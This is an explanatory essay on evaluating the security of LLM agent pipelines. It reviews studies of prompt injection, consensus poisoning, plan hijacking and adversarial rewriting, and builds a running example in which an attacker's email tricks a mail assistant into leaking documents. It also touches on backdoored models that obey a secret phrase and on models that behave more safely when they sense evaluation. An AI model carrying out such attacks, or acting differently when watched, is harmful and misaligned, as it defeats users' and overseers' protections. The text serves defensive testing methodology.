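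A weak attacker can make a pairing look more secure than it is. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) varied both the underlying model and the way the agents were connected. Before the researchers optimised their attack, the most vulnerable arrangement differed from model to model. Afterwards, the arrangements differed less in vulnerability, and the highest success rates were similar on every model. The researchers conclude that the weakness comes mainly from how the agents interact, though a weakness shared by all the models could also explain the result. In either case, the result suggests that B's 12% with model X might rise under a better attack.

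### A study that varied only the models

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* that vulnerability to attack is "fundamentally an architectural property". They began with 147 records of agents at work, in which people had marked 836 errors. They looked for errors that an attacker could cause on purpose, that recurred at the same point in the pipeline and that spread to later steps. They sorted 452 of the errors into four classes.

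| Attack class | What the attacker does | Records with a matching error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | Plants instructions in material that an agent retrieves | 102 |
| Consensus poisoning | Supplies one false result, which the coordinating agent accepts without comparing it with others | 78 |
| Plan hijacking | Makes the pipeline believe that the task is already complete | 56 |
| Agent substitution | Answers in place of a legitimate agent | 77 |

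The records come from *TRAIL* (2025), a collection made for finding errors in agents' work. Bappy and colleagues call them production traces, but the agents were working on two benchmarks, GAIA and SWE-bench, and the errors are ordinary mistakes. Their example for prompt injection is an agent that falsely claimed to have run a search. For agent substitution, they counted agents that repeated a failed tool call without checking who answered. This error was most common in the SWE-bench records, which *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) describes as coming from a single-agent system. The records can help testers choose attacks to try, but they don't show that the attacks would work.

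To test the attacks, Bappy and colleagues built a pipeline of ten agents. An orchestrator and a planner assign work to two researchers, an analyst and a coder. A reviewer and a critic examine the results, and a summariser and a validator produce the final answer. The team ran this pipeline with GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, using three increasingly strong versions of each attack. They report 1,080 runs with an attack and 90 without. In the runs without an attack, the pipeline was right 80% of the time.

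| Attack class | What counts as success | Success rate across the three models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | The planted text passes through at least two handovers and no agent flags it | 61–72% |
| Consensus poisoning | The orchestrator accepts the false result without verification | 79–83% |
| Plan hijacking | The pipeline carries out less than half of its plan | 81–86% |
| Agent substitution | Later agents accept the false agent's answer and pass it on | 76–78% |

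The pipeline seldom recovered after a successful attack. The best recovery rate was 22%, for Claude under agent substitution. Under prompt injection and plan hijacking, every model's recovery rate was below 10%.

The text calls prompt injection the most effective attack and cites the success rates, but prompt injection's rates are the lowest of the four. It did reduce the accuracy of the final answers most, so it may have been the most harmful. The number of runs is also unclear. Twenty tasks, three versions, four attacks and three models make 720 runs, but 30 tasks would give both the 1,080 attack runs and the 90 others.

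The main argument for an architectural cause is that success rates differed much more between attacks than between models. Bappy and colleagues report that prompt injection rates differed by at most 7 points between models, while prompt injection and plan hijacking differed by 25 points, a ratio they call roughly fourfold. But the prompt injection rates they print span 11 points, so the ratio is closer to two. Even a fourfold ratio would not support an architectural cause. Each attack has its own definition of success, and the pipeline was the same in every run, so differences between attacks don't measure its effect.

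The experiment resembles testing only design A in the example, where attacks succeeded 60% of the time with one model and 58% with the other. Given those figures, the model could still matter a great deal in design B. The researchers would have had to add the missing checks and repeat the attacks to show that their absence causes the vulnerability. They recommend checks such as verified identities for agents and agreement between several agents before the pipeline adopts a plan, but don't test them.

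They also offer a formula. If G is the pipeline, M the underlying model and Aₖ an attack, the chance of success is

S(G, M, Aₖ) = Pr[Bₖ(m, e) = 0],

where Bₖ is a rule about a message m that travels along a connection e, and 0 means that the message breaks the rule. Since M doesn't appear on the right, they conclude that changing the model leaves the chance of success unchanged. But the models write most of the messages, so changing the model can change how often a message breaks the rule. Their own measurements for prompt injection vary from model to model.

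In the study, attacks succeeded in more than 60% of runs with models from three companies, so switching from one of these models to another would not make this pipeline secure.

### Fact-checking pipelines and ten queries

*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) compares pipelines that search for evidence about a political claim and judge it true or false. The attacker rewords the claim without changing its meaning to make the pipeline give the wrong verdict. It sees only the verdicts and has ten queries for each claim. One copy of GPT-4o writes the new wording, and another revises the first copy's instructions after each failure.

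| Pipeline | How it finds evidence | Accuracy without attack | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | Web search built into the model's service | 86% | 20% |
| ICL | Google search, then Qwen2-VL-72B | 71% | 30% |
| Verifact | Google search, then GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 40% |
| ClaimBuster | Word matching, in an older system | 61% | 97% |

Bethany and colleagues associate these differences with how a pipeline retrieves evidence, how closely it connects retrieval to judgement, and how accurate it is before the attack. Initial accuracy measures performance, not design, and it doesn't fit all the results, because Verifact is more accurate than ICL but was easier to fool. The other two factors are plausible, but the four pipelines also use different models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the design from that of the model. The researchers acknowledge that they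 used correlations to infer which stage each kind of rewording affects. A controlled test could replace ClaimBuster's word matching with a web search and keep the rest of the pipeline the same.

ClaimBuster's 97% also depends on what counts as a success. When it can't match a reworded claim, it often answers that it doesn't have enough information. Bethany and colleagues count this as a wrong answer, but the attack would have failed for someone who wants a false claim certified as true.

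### Finding the step that failed

Bethany and colleagues saw only the final verdicts in their study of fact-checking, but a tester who has built the application can record everything that passes between its parts. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much such records help in tracing a failure. They collected 220 runs from three agent systems that had failed in ordinary use, without an attacker. Experts marked the part responsible and the decisive step in each run, and language models were then asked to find both.

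With complete records, the best method that only read them identified the part responsible for a failure 66% of the time and the step responsible 30% of the time. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, these rates fell to 54% and 17%. Letting the method rerun the system from a suspect step raised the rate for steps to 33%. These rates are too low for a tester to leave the diagnosis to a model, but an attack should be easier to trace than an ordinary failure because the tester knows the planted text and can search for it in each message.

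Tracing gets harder when the injected text stays in the application for a long time. *AgentTracer* (2026) follows an injection back to where it entered. If the injection came from the agent's memory, the method can search earlier sessions for the action that stored it. In an exploratory test on 45 such cases, it found the entry point more than 85% of the time. It works less well when the agent's reasoning is missing from the record.

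In the mail assistant's record, the false address and the sentence about the phone call appear in the attacker's email, the reader's answer and the checker's input. The tester can change one message at a time and rerun the assistant from that point, several times for each change.

| Change | Result | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Put the real office address in the reader's answer | The lease goes to the office | The false address entered through the reader |
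| Keep the false address but delete the sentence about the phone call | The checker blocks nine mails out of ten | The sentence persuaded the checker |
| Restore the sentence and run the checker on two other models | Both usually approve | The weakness isn't peculiar to one model |

People can still disagree about which step failed. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) defines the root cause as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. By that definition, the root cause here is the reader's answer, even though the reader correctly reported what the message said. Chen and colleagues instead blame a later step if its job was to catch the mistake, which here means the checker. Both definitions assign the fault to a step in the run and leave out the question of whether the plan should have let an attacker's sentence reach the checker.

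### Repair or redesign

A failure calls for a new design if preventing it means changing what a part of the application is allowed to see or do, or what the parts pass to each other. Otherwise, a repair may be enough.

| Cause of the leak | Response |
| --- | --- |
| The code gave the planner the text of incoming mail | Repair: correct the code |
| The checker's prompt never mentioned changes of address | Repair: improve the prompt |
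| The checker's model approved the mail, but several others reliably refuse | Repair: replace the model, and name the tested models in the claim |
| The attacker's sentence persuades every model tried as the checker | Redesign: stop passing the reader's full answer to the checker |
| The checker sees only the address and still can't tell that it is false | Redesign: have the code ask the user to confirm any address that came from a message |

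The mail assistant's leak belongs in the fourth row. The tester could try a stricter prompt first, but the checker would still read text that an attacker can rewrite, and a new attack might get past it. Even the redesign in that row would not be enough if the checker then approved the bare address, since a well-forged message contains no sign that the address is wrong. The change in the last row relies on the user, rather than a model, to notice the forgery.

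A success rate alone may not show whether a repair is enough. Bethany and colleagues added a model that simplified each claim before the fact-checking pipeline read it. This lowered the attack success rate from 30% to 11% on ICL and from 97% to 58% on ClaimBuster. They conclude that ClaimBuster's weakness is architectural, because most of the attacks still worked. Word matching is probably a poor basis for the design, but these figures alone don't prove it. The simplifier stopped a larger share of the successful attacks on ICL, but the success rate fell by about twice as many percentage points on ClaimBuster. The attacks also appear to have been written without the simplifier in place, so an attacker who adapts to it may succeed more often, even on ICL.

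A mistake that keeps recurring may justify a redesign even if each instance can be repaired, as with the address checks in Multics. If programmers keep passing the wrong text to the mail assistant's planner, designers could run the planner as a separate program with no access to the mailbox. The same mistake would then no longer expose the planner to an attacker's text.

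## What it shows when no attack succeeds

Suppose the company redesigns the mail assistant so that the checker no longer receives the reader's answers and the code asks the user to confirm any address that came from a message. A tester builds the new version and attacks it with a model that had no part in the earlier tests. The attacker knows the plan, uses all 500 practice runs and ten final attempts, and never gets a private document out. How much the tester can conclude about the design from this result depends mainly on how often the same attacker would have beaten a weak design.

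### What failed attacks can't prove

The claim that no attacker within the threat model can defeat this design covers every email such an attacker could write. Although one reproduced leak is enough to refute it, even a million failed emails don't prove it, because the attacker could write others and the model may later approve an email it once blocked.

The best-known statement of this problem is about ordinary software. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Dijkstra (1970) wrote that testing a program is a way "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His example was a machine at his university that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. Each multiplication took only tens of microseconds, but trying all 2⁵⁴ pairs would have taken more than 10,000 years. A tester could try only a tiny fraction of them and might miss whole classes of critical cases.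 Dijkstra's remedy was to look inside the mechanism and reason from its structure. The proofs about the Dual LLM pattern do this for the parts that are code, but nobody can yet do it for a checker that is a language model.

Roger Schell, who had attacked Multics with Karger, wrote in *Computer Security* (1979) that the Air Force was fortunate its computers were so easy to break into. He expected the greater danger to come later, once a tiger team had failed and people could plausibly argue that the computer was therefore secure. He compared such people to the Germans, who trusted their Enigma cipher machine throughout the war because they never had direct proof that the British had broken it. He had made a similar complaint in 1973 about "the illusory results of penetration teams", in a passage quoted in *Why Proper Security is Not a Reality* (2007).

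### How a failed search can be evidence

Searchers can still learn a good deal from a search that finds nothing. In June 2009 an Air France jet disappeared over the Atlantic, and two years of searching failed to find the wreck. Stone, Keller and colleagues then calculated a probability for each possible location, using the failed searches as part of the evidence (*Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, 2014). The next expedition used their results and found the wreckage after one week of undersea search.

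Suppose a wreck is equally likely to be inside or outside a search area, and a search would find it 80% of the time if it were there. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the wreck is in the area falls from 50% to 17%. If the search would find it only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to 47%, so finding nothing is very weak evidence that the wreck is elsewhere.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to attacks on AI models, and it works for designs too. The tester compares two possibilities, that the design is unacceptable and that it is acceptable. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unacceptable design, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A campaign without a success, or clean campaign, then has probability 1 − q₁ in the first case and 1 − q₀ in the second. By Bayes' rule, the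 tester multiplies the odds that the design is unacceptable by the ratio of these probabilities. If n campaigns are independent, the tester multiplies n times:

odds after = odds before × [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

An attack can count as a success against an acceptable design because of a false alarm, such as a judge's mistake, or because the company tolerates rare leaks. If the company accepts only designs that never leak, q₀ consists entirely of false alarms.

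The formula shows why a high attack success rate doesn't by itself make an attacker useful for testing. When q₁ and q₀ are both 0.9, as in one of Kaur's examples, a clean campaign is no evidence because it is equally unlikely for either kind of design. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, one clean campaign divides the odds by nine. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.85, five clean campaigns together divide the odds by only 7.6.

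The same formula applies to fixed benchmarks, where each prompt is one trial. If each prompt succeeds 0.1% of the time against an unacceptable model and 0.05% against an acceptable one, it takes about 4,400 failed prompts to match that ninefold reduction. Kaur chose all these rates as illustrations, and they don't describe any published attacker.

### Three clean campaigns

Suppose the tester considers the new mail assistant equally likely to be acceptable or unacceptable, takes q₀ to be 0.1, and runs three independent campaigns that find nothing. If q₁ is 0.8, the odds that the assistant is unacceptable fall from 1 to (0.2/0.9)³, or 0.011, which is a probability of about 1%. If q₁ is 0.3, the odds fall only to (0.7/0.9)³, or 0.47, which is a probability of 32%.

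The result also depends on whether the campaigns are independent. Suppose q₁ is 0.8 because the attacker always finds four-fifths of the weaknesses an unacceptable design might have and never finds the rest. The second and third campaigns then miss whatever the first one missed, so all three provide no more evidence than one and leave an 18% chance that the design is unacceptable.

| Attacker | After one clean campaign | After three | After ten |
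| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| q₁ = 0.8, independent campaigns | 18% | 1% | Less than 0.001% |
| q₁ = 0.3, independent campaigns | 44% | 32% | 7% |
| q₁ = 0.8, one shared blind spot | 18% | 18% | 18% |

Starting from even odds that a new design is unacceptable may be too generous. Nasr and colleagues defeated most of the twelve defences they tested more than 90% of the time, although developers had originally reported almost no successful attacks on many of them. If the tester starts from a 90% chance that the design is unacceptable, three campaigns without a successful attack reduce that chance to 9% with the stronger attacker, but only to 81% with the weaker one.

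Kaur's rule is to release a system only when the odds that it is unacceptable are at most 1/L, where L is the cost of releasing an unacceptable system divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. If a leaking mail assistant would cost the company 100 times as much as a delay, the odds must be at most 0.01. Starting from even odds, reaching that threshold takes four clean campaigns by the attacker with q₁ = 0.8, or 19 by the one with q₁ = 0.3.

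### Why the campaign is the unit

An attacker model bases each email on the earlier ones. If it impersonates the landlord early on, most of its 500 practice emails will probably be variations on that idea, and their failures will have much the same cause. Kaur therefore counts a whole campaign as one trial. Another trial must use a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from earlier campaigns.

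Counting attempts instead of campaigns can greatly exaggerate the evidence. Suppose the tester treats the 500 practice emails as separate trials, each with a 1% chance of success against an unacceptable design and a 0.1% chance against an acceptable one. The formula then gives (0.99/0.999)⁵⁰⁰, or 0.011. A single campaign with no successful attack would appear to provide as much evidence as three such campaigns with q₁ = 0.8. Kaur considers this the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the formula in their own favour.

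Companies that buy automated attacks from a supplier face the same problem. According to *GreyZone* (2026), which examines such services, one attempt may be a single attack text or a series of exchanges in which the attacker uses feedback. A buyer who learns that 2,000 attempts failed needs to ask how many fresh starts they came from.

### Planting weaknesses to measure the attacker

The tester can't estimate q₁ from the design under test, because nobody knows yet whether that design is unacceptable. Kaur's solution is to estimate it from a positive control, a target known to have the problem. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build such targets but almost never report how often their attacks succeed against them.

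The tester can copy the application's test build and plant a known weakness in each copy. The attacker gets the same instructions, knowledge and budget as in the real test, and no hint about the weakness. For example, the tester might plant three weaknesses in separate copies of the mail assistant and run ten campaigns against each copy.

| Planted weakness | Campaigns that got a private document out |
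| --- | --- |
| The planner sees the subject line of incoming mail | 10 of 10 |
| The code doesn't ask for confirmation if the address came from an attachment | 9 of 10 |
| The confirmation question shows the recipient's name but not the address | 5 of 10 |

The attacker succeeded in 24 of 30 campaigns, which gives q₁ = 0.8. This average shouldn't be used in the formula for three clean campaigns, because the attacker misses some kinds of weakness more often than others. If an unacceptable design is equally likely to have each kind, the chance that all three campaigns miss it is the average of 0³, 0.1³ and 0.5³, or 4.2%. Using the average q₁ gives only 0.2³, or 0.8%. Three clean campaigns therefore leave a 5% chance that the design is unacceptable, instead of 1%. Nearly all of that 5% comes from the hardest weakness, so the tester learns more from planting more kinds of hard weakness than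 from running more campaigns against easy ones.

q₁ is also uncertain when estimated from few campaigns. If eight of ten independent campaigns succeed, the 95% confidence interval for q₁ runs from 44% to 97%. If q₁ is 44%, three campaigns with no successful attack still leave a 19% chance that the design is unacceptable.

Some attackers find nothing on targets with known flaws. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) describes a program that assigns 245 agents to attack a website. It produced 27 findings on one public practice site but no confirmed findings on a sister site known to be vulnerable to SQL injection. The program confirms an injection only if an agent shows a reproducible difference between normal and attack requests, and these runs ended before any agent had done so. Someone who didn't know about the flaw might have taken the failure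 of 245 agents as strong evidence that the site was secure.

An attacker can also be reliable against one kind of weakness and poor against another. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 attacks on a single target with known weaknesses. Gemini Flash-Lite, the most reliable attacker, fully exploited the target in 85% of its runs. But it never used a password found in one service to enter another, so it might miss any weakness that requires this step. The study also shows that a technical fault can look like a failure to find a weakness. Some of Claude's runs failed because the service was overloaded and the testing program didn't try again. If crashes are just as common in the campaigns against planted weaknesses, q₁ already accounts for them. Otherwise the tester should repeat the crashed campaigns.

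### How realistic the planted weaknesses are

Planted flaws may be easier to find than the design's real ones, because a tester can plant only flaws that somebody has thought of, and the designers presumably overlooked the real ones. That would make q₁ too high. Testers can get more realistic examples by restoring flaws that earlier tests found by surprise, such as the checker's access to the reader's full answer. But an attacker found those flaws, so they still don't represent the ones that every attacker has missed.

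In an extreme case that Schell describes, the tiger team attacking Multics inserted a trap door, a hidden way past the security checks, into the manufacturer's master copy of the operating system. It took up fewer than ten of about 100,000 instructions and required a password. The manufacturer couldn't find it even after learning that it existed and how it worked. For a weakness hidden on purpose, q₁ may be close to zero. In an LLM application, the equivalent could be an underlying model secretly trained to obey a particular phrase. The tester can't count on an attacker to find that phrase by chance, and should exclude such tampering from the claim unless there is other evidence that it didn't happen.

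The application's models may also behave differently in the main test than in the copies with planted flaws. Kaur warns that a model may act more safely when it infers that it is being evaluated. If the checker becomes cautious only in the main test, q₁ will be too high for that test, and the formula will overstate the evidence from the clean campaigns. The tester can reduce this risk by using the same mailbox, prompts and requests in both.

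Researchers can also plant effects to check a comparison between designs. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) adds an artificial defence effect of known size to recorded runs and counts how often a statistical test detects it. For an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B, with four runs for each version, the test always detected a five-percentage-point change in the success rate but detected a two-point change only 28% of the time. If a comparison that small shows no difference between two mail assistants, one could still be two points worse than the other.

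### Campaigns that miss the same weaknesses

Running another campaign with a new random seed changes the attacker's random choices, but the same model will probably try many of the same ideas. The tester can use the planted weaknesses to measure how much this matters. Suppose the tester plants 20 weaknesses, runs three campaigns against each, and finds that a campaign misses 20% of them on average. If the misses are independent, all three campaigns should miss a given weakness less than 1% of the time, so together they will probably find all 20. If all three miss the same four weaknesses, the second and third campaigns found nothing that the first had missed.

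*From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) recommends a similar check for AI agents that look for flaws in ordinary software. None of the attackers it tested reported every known vulnerability in a single run, so the researchers combined the results of repeated runs and measured how much the valid findings overlapped. A third run is likely to be useful if the second finds mostly new flaws, but if the second repeats the first run's findings, the tester may learn more from changing the attacker.

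Two attacker models from different companies can still miss the same weakness. For example, both might mostly write persuasive text and never test what happens when an attachment is missing. The tester should therefore run every attacker against the same planted weaknesses and record which ones they all miss.

### False alarms and designs in between

q₀ is harder to estimate because doing so requires a design known to be acceptable. The tester can at least measure how often the scoring program reports a false alarm. *MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark that uses programs to detect successful attacks on mobile apps, includes a test in which the attacking program does nothing, so any success the benchmark reports must be a false alarm. The tester could similarly send the mail assistant only harmless messages and check whether the scoring program reports a leak.

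This doesn't catch false alarms that occur only during an attack. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), AI agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities in about 25 web applications, with a program to demonstrate each vulnerability. People who checked them found that some worked only in the test environment. In another case, an agent claimed that one user could access another's data, but both users were supposed to have access.

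The exact value of q₀ matters little as long as it is low. With q₁ = 0.8 and three clean campaigns, the chance that the design is unacceptable is 0.8% if q₀ = 0, 1.1% if q₀ = 0.1, and 6% if q₀ = 0.5. A tester who doesn't know q₀ can be cautious by using the highest plausible value, which makes the evidence look weaker. Checking each reported success by hand lowers q₀, but a false alarm can still end a campaign early. If the attacker stops after reporting a success that a reviewer then rejects, the tester should let it continue before calling the campaign clean.

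The two-way division also leaves out designs that fall in between. Suppose the company will accept a design that loses 10% of campaigns, but the mail assistant loses 15%. Three campaigns without a successful attack would lower the estimated chance that its rate is 15% rather than 10% only from 50% to 46%. The 1% figure applies only to designs that the attacker would beat in about 80% of campaigns.

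### No successes in 520 attempts

When no attack succeeds, testers often report an upper limit on the success rate. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is 5%. For 520 attempts, the limit is 0.57%, or about one in 174. If the true rate were any higher, all 520 attempts would fail less than 5% of the time.

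The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is roughly 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have seen no complications in a series of more than 30 patients. After 100 operations without complications, a surgeon can rule out a complication rate above about 3% with 95% confidence.

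The limit doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.57%, because such a statement needs a prior, a judgement made before the test about which rates are likely. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) warns that different priors meant to be neutral can give conflicting answers when the event being counted has not yet occurred. With 520 failed attacks, for example, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely puts the 95% limit at 0.57%, but the Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral choice, puts it at about 0.37%. The paper recommends using whatever one knows about the subject and argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative". For the mail assistant, that means considering how similar designs have done against capable attackers.

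When a claim is about a rate, finding no successful attacks can be stronger evidence than finding one. If the tester is comparing success rates of 0.2% and 0.1%, then by Kaur's formulas 520 failures favour the lower rate by a factor of 1.7, while one success in 520 attempts favours the higher rate by a factor of only 1.2. In Kaur's own example, which compares 1% with 0.5%, even one success favours the lower rate, because more than one would be expected at either rate. A single leak still refutes the claim that the mail assistant never leaks.

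The 520 attempts may also contain less information than their number suggests. Testers often write many prompts from one template, and those prompts tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With 25 prompts to a template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation when calculating the limit itself.

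Even a correct limit applies only to the inputs the tester used. If one in 100,000 of the tester's emails would make the assistant leak, a set of 520 would almost certainly contain none of them. But an attacker who discovers what those emails have in common can send only emails of that kind and succeed every time. Kaur makes the general point that a low failure rate over test inputs places no limit on the failure rate over other inputs, unless there is some reason to think that the two are alike. Surgeons can use the rule of three more safely, because their next patients will probably resemble the previous ones and aren't trying to make the operation fail. In 1979, Schell similarly objected to expressing the threat to a computer as a single probability, because doing so can imply a random accident instead of a planned attack.

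Campaigns partly avoid this problem because the attacker chooses its inputs in order to succeed. But even if none of ten campaigns succeeds, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share that would succeed is still 26%, and that limit applies only to this attacker with this budget.

### Penetrate and patch

If an attack succeeds, the obvious response is to repair the weakness and test again. Security teams in the 1970s worked this way, and their critics called it "penetrate and patch". *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* describes the work as usually endless, because more flaws kept appearing. Some repairs introduced new flaws, and some flaws could not be repaired because the system depended on them to operate.

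Schell had seen this happen several times. After his team broke into the Pentagon's GCOS system, another government organisation worked hard to repair essentially the same system, and the team easily got around the repairs. Honeywell then produced a new Multics computer that corrected every implementation flaw the team had reported. The team broke into it too, through a flaw that the corrections had created.

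Schell thought repairs were likely to be flawed because most holes came from oversights in a difficult design problem, and the people making the repairs faced the same problem. He also found that new attackers tended to discover new holes even after earlier teams had found all they could. An attacker needs only one hole that the defender missed. In their Multics report, Karger and Schell concluded that patches and add-ons could not fix the basic insecurity of the systems of their day, and that the hardware and software would have to be rebuilt with security as a requirement.

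The same could happen to the mail assistant if, after every leak, the company added another warning to the checker's prompt instead of changing what the checker reads. A long list of warnings could also make the checker refuse more harmless mail.

Repairs are still useful. A leak that strangers can exploit needs fixing immediately, and automated attackers make retesting much easier than it was in the 1970s. Schell rejected the idea that a system must be secure once a team has patched every hole it could find.

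In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, researchers patched some of the vulnerable applications and reran the same demonstration programs. This quickly shows whether a patch does anything, but it tests only one attack, and an adaptive attacker would look for another way to exploit the same weakness. The tester should therefore start new campaigns after each repair and count only those, because earlier clean campaigns tested a different version of the design.

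### When the attacker has helped to improve the design

New campaigns by the same attacker are much weaker evidence than the first ones. Suppose the mail assistant begins with ten weaknesses, and the attacker can find eight of them. Once the company has repaired those eight, the attacker will fail in every campaign, although two weaknesses remain.

Planted weaknesses won't reveal the problem. The attacker may still find 80% of them, because it finds ordinary flaws as well as it did before, but the two flaws left in the design survived because this attacker misses them. Against this design, q₁ is zero, and a tester who sets it to 0.8 will be far too confident. The same problem affects GPT-Red's low success rate against GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

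A company can deal with this by keeping one attacker out of development and using it only on the finished version. This attacker should differ from the others in more than its random seed. If the attack succeeds and the company repairs the weakness, the attacker has become part of development, and the next version needs a new one. Kaur similarly recommends that independent bodies keep some benchmark test material under controlled access.

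A company can also fit a design to an attacker without repairing anything, by trying many versions and keeping one that survives. Suppose it tries 20 wordings of the checker's prompt, none of them acceptable, and each campaign has an 80% chance of beating any given wording. Each wording then has a 0.8% chance of surviving three independent campaigns, and there is a 15% chance that at least one of the 20 survives. Kaur's proposal that evaluators publish their methods and decision criteria in advance would make such selection easier to see. The company should report the 19 wordings that failed along with the one that survived, because the failures suggest that rewording the checker's prompt can't fix the problem.
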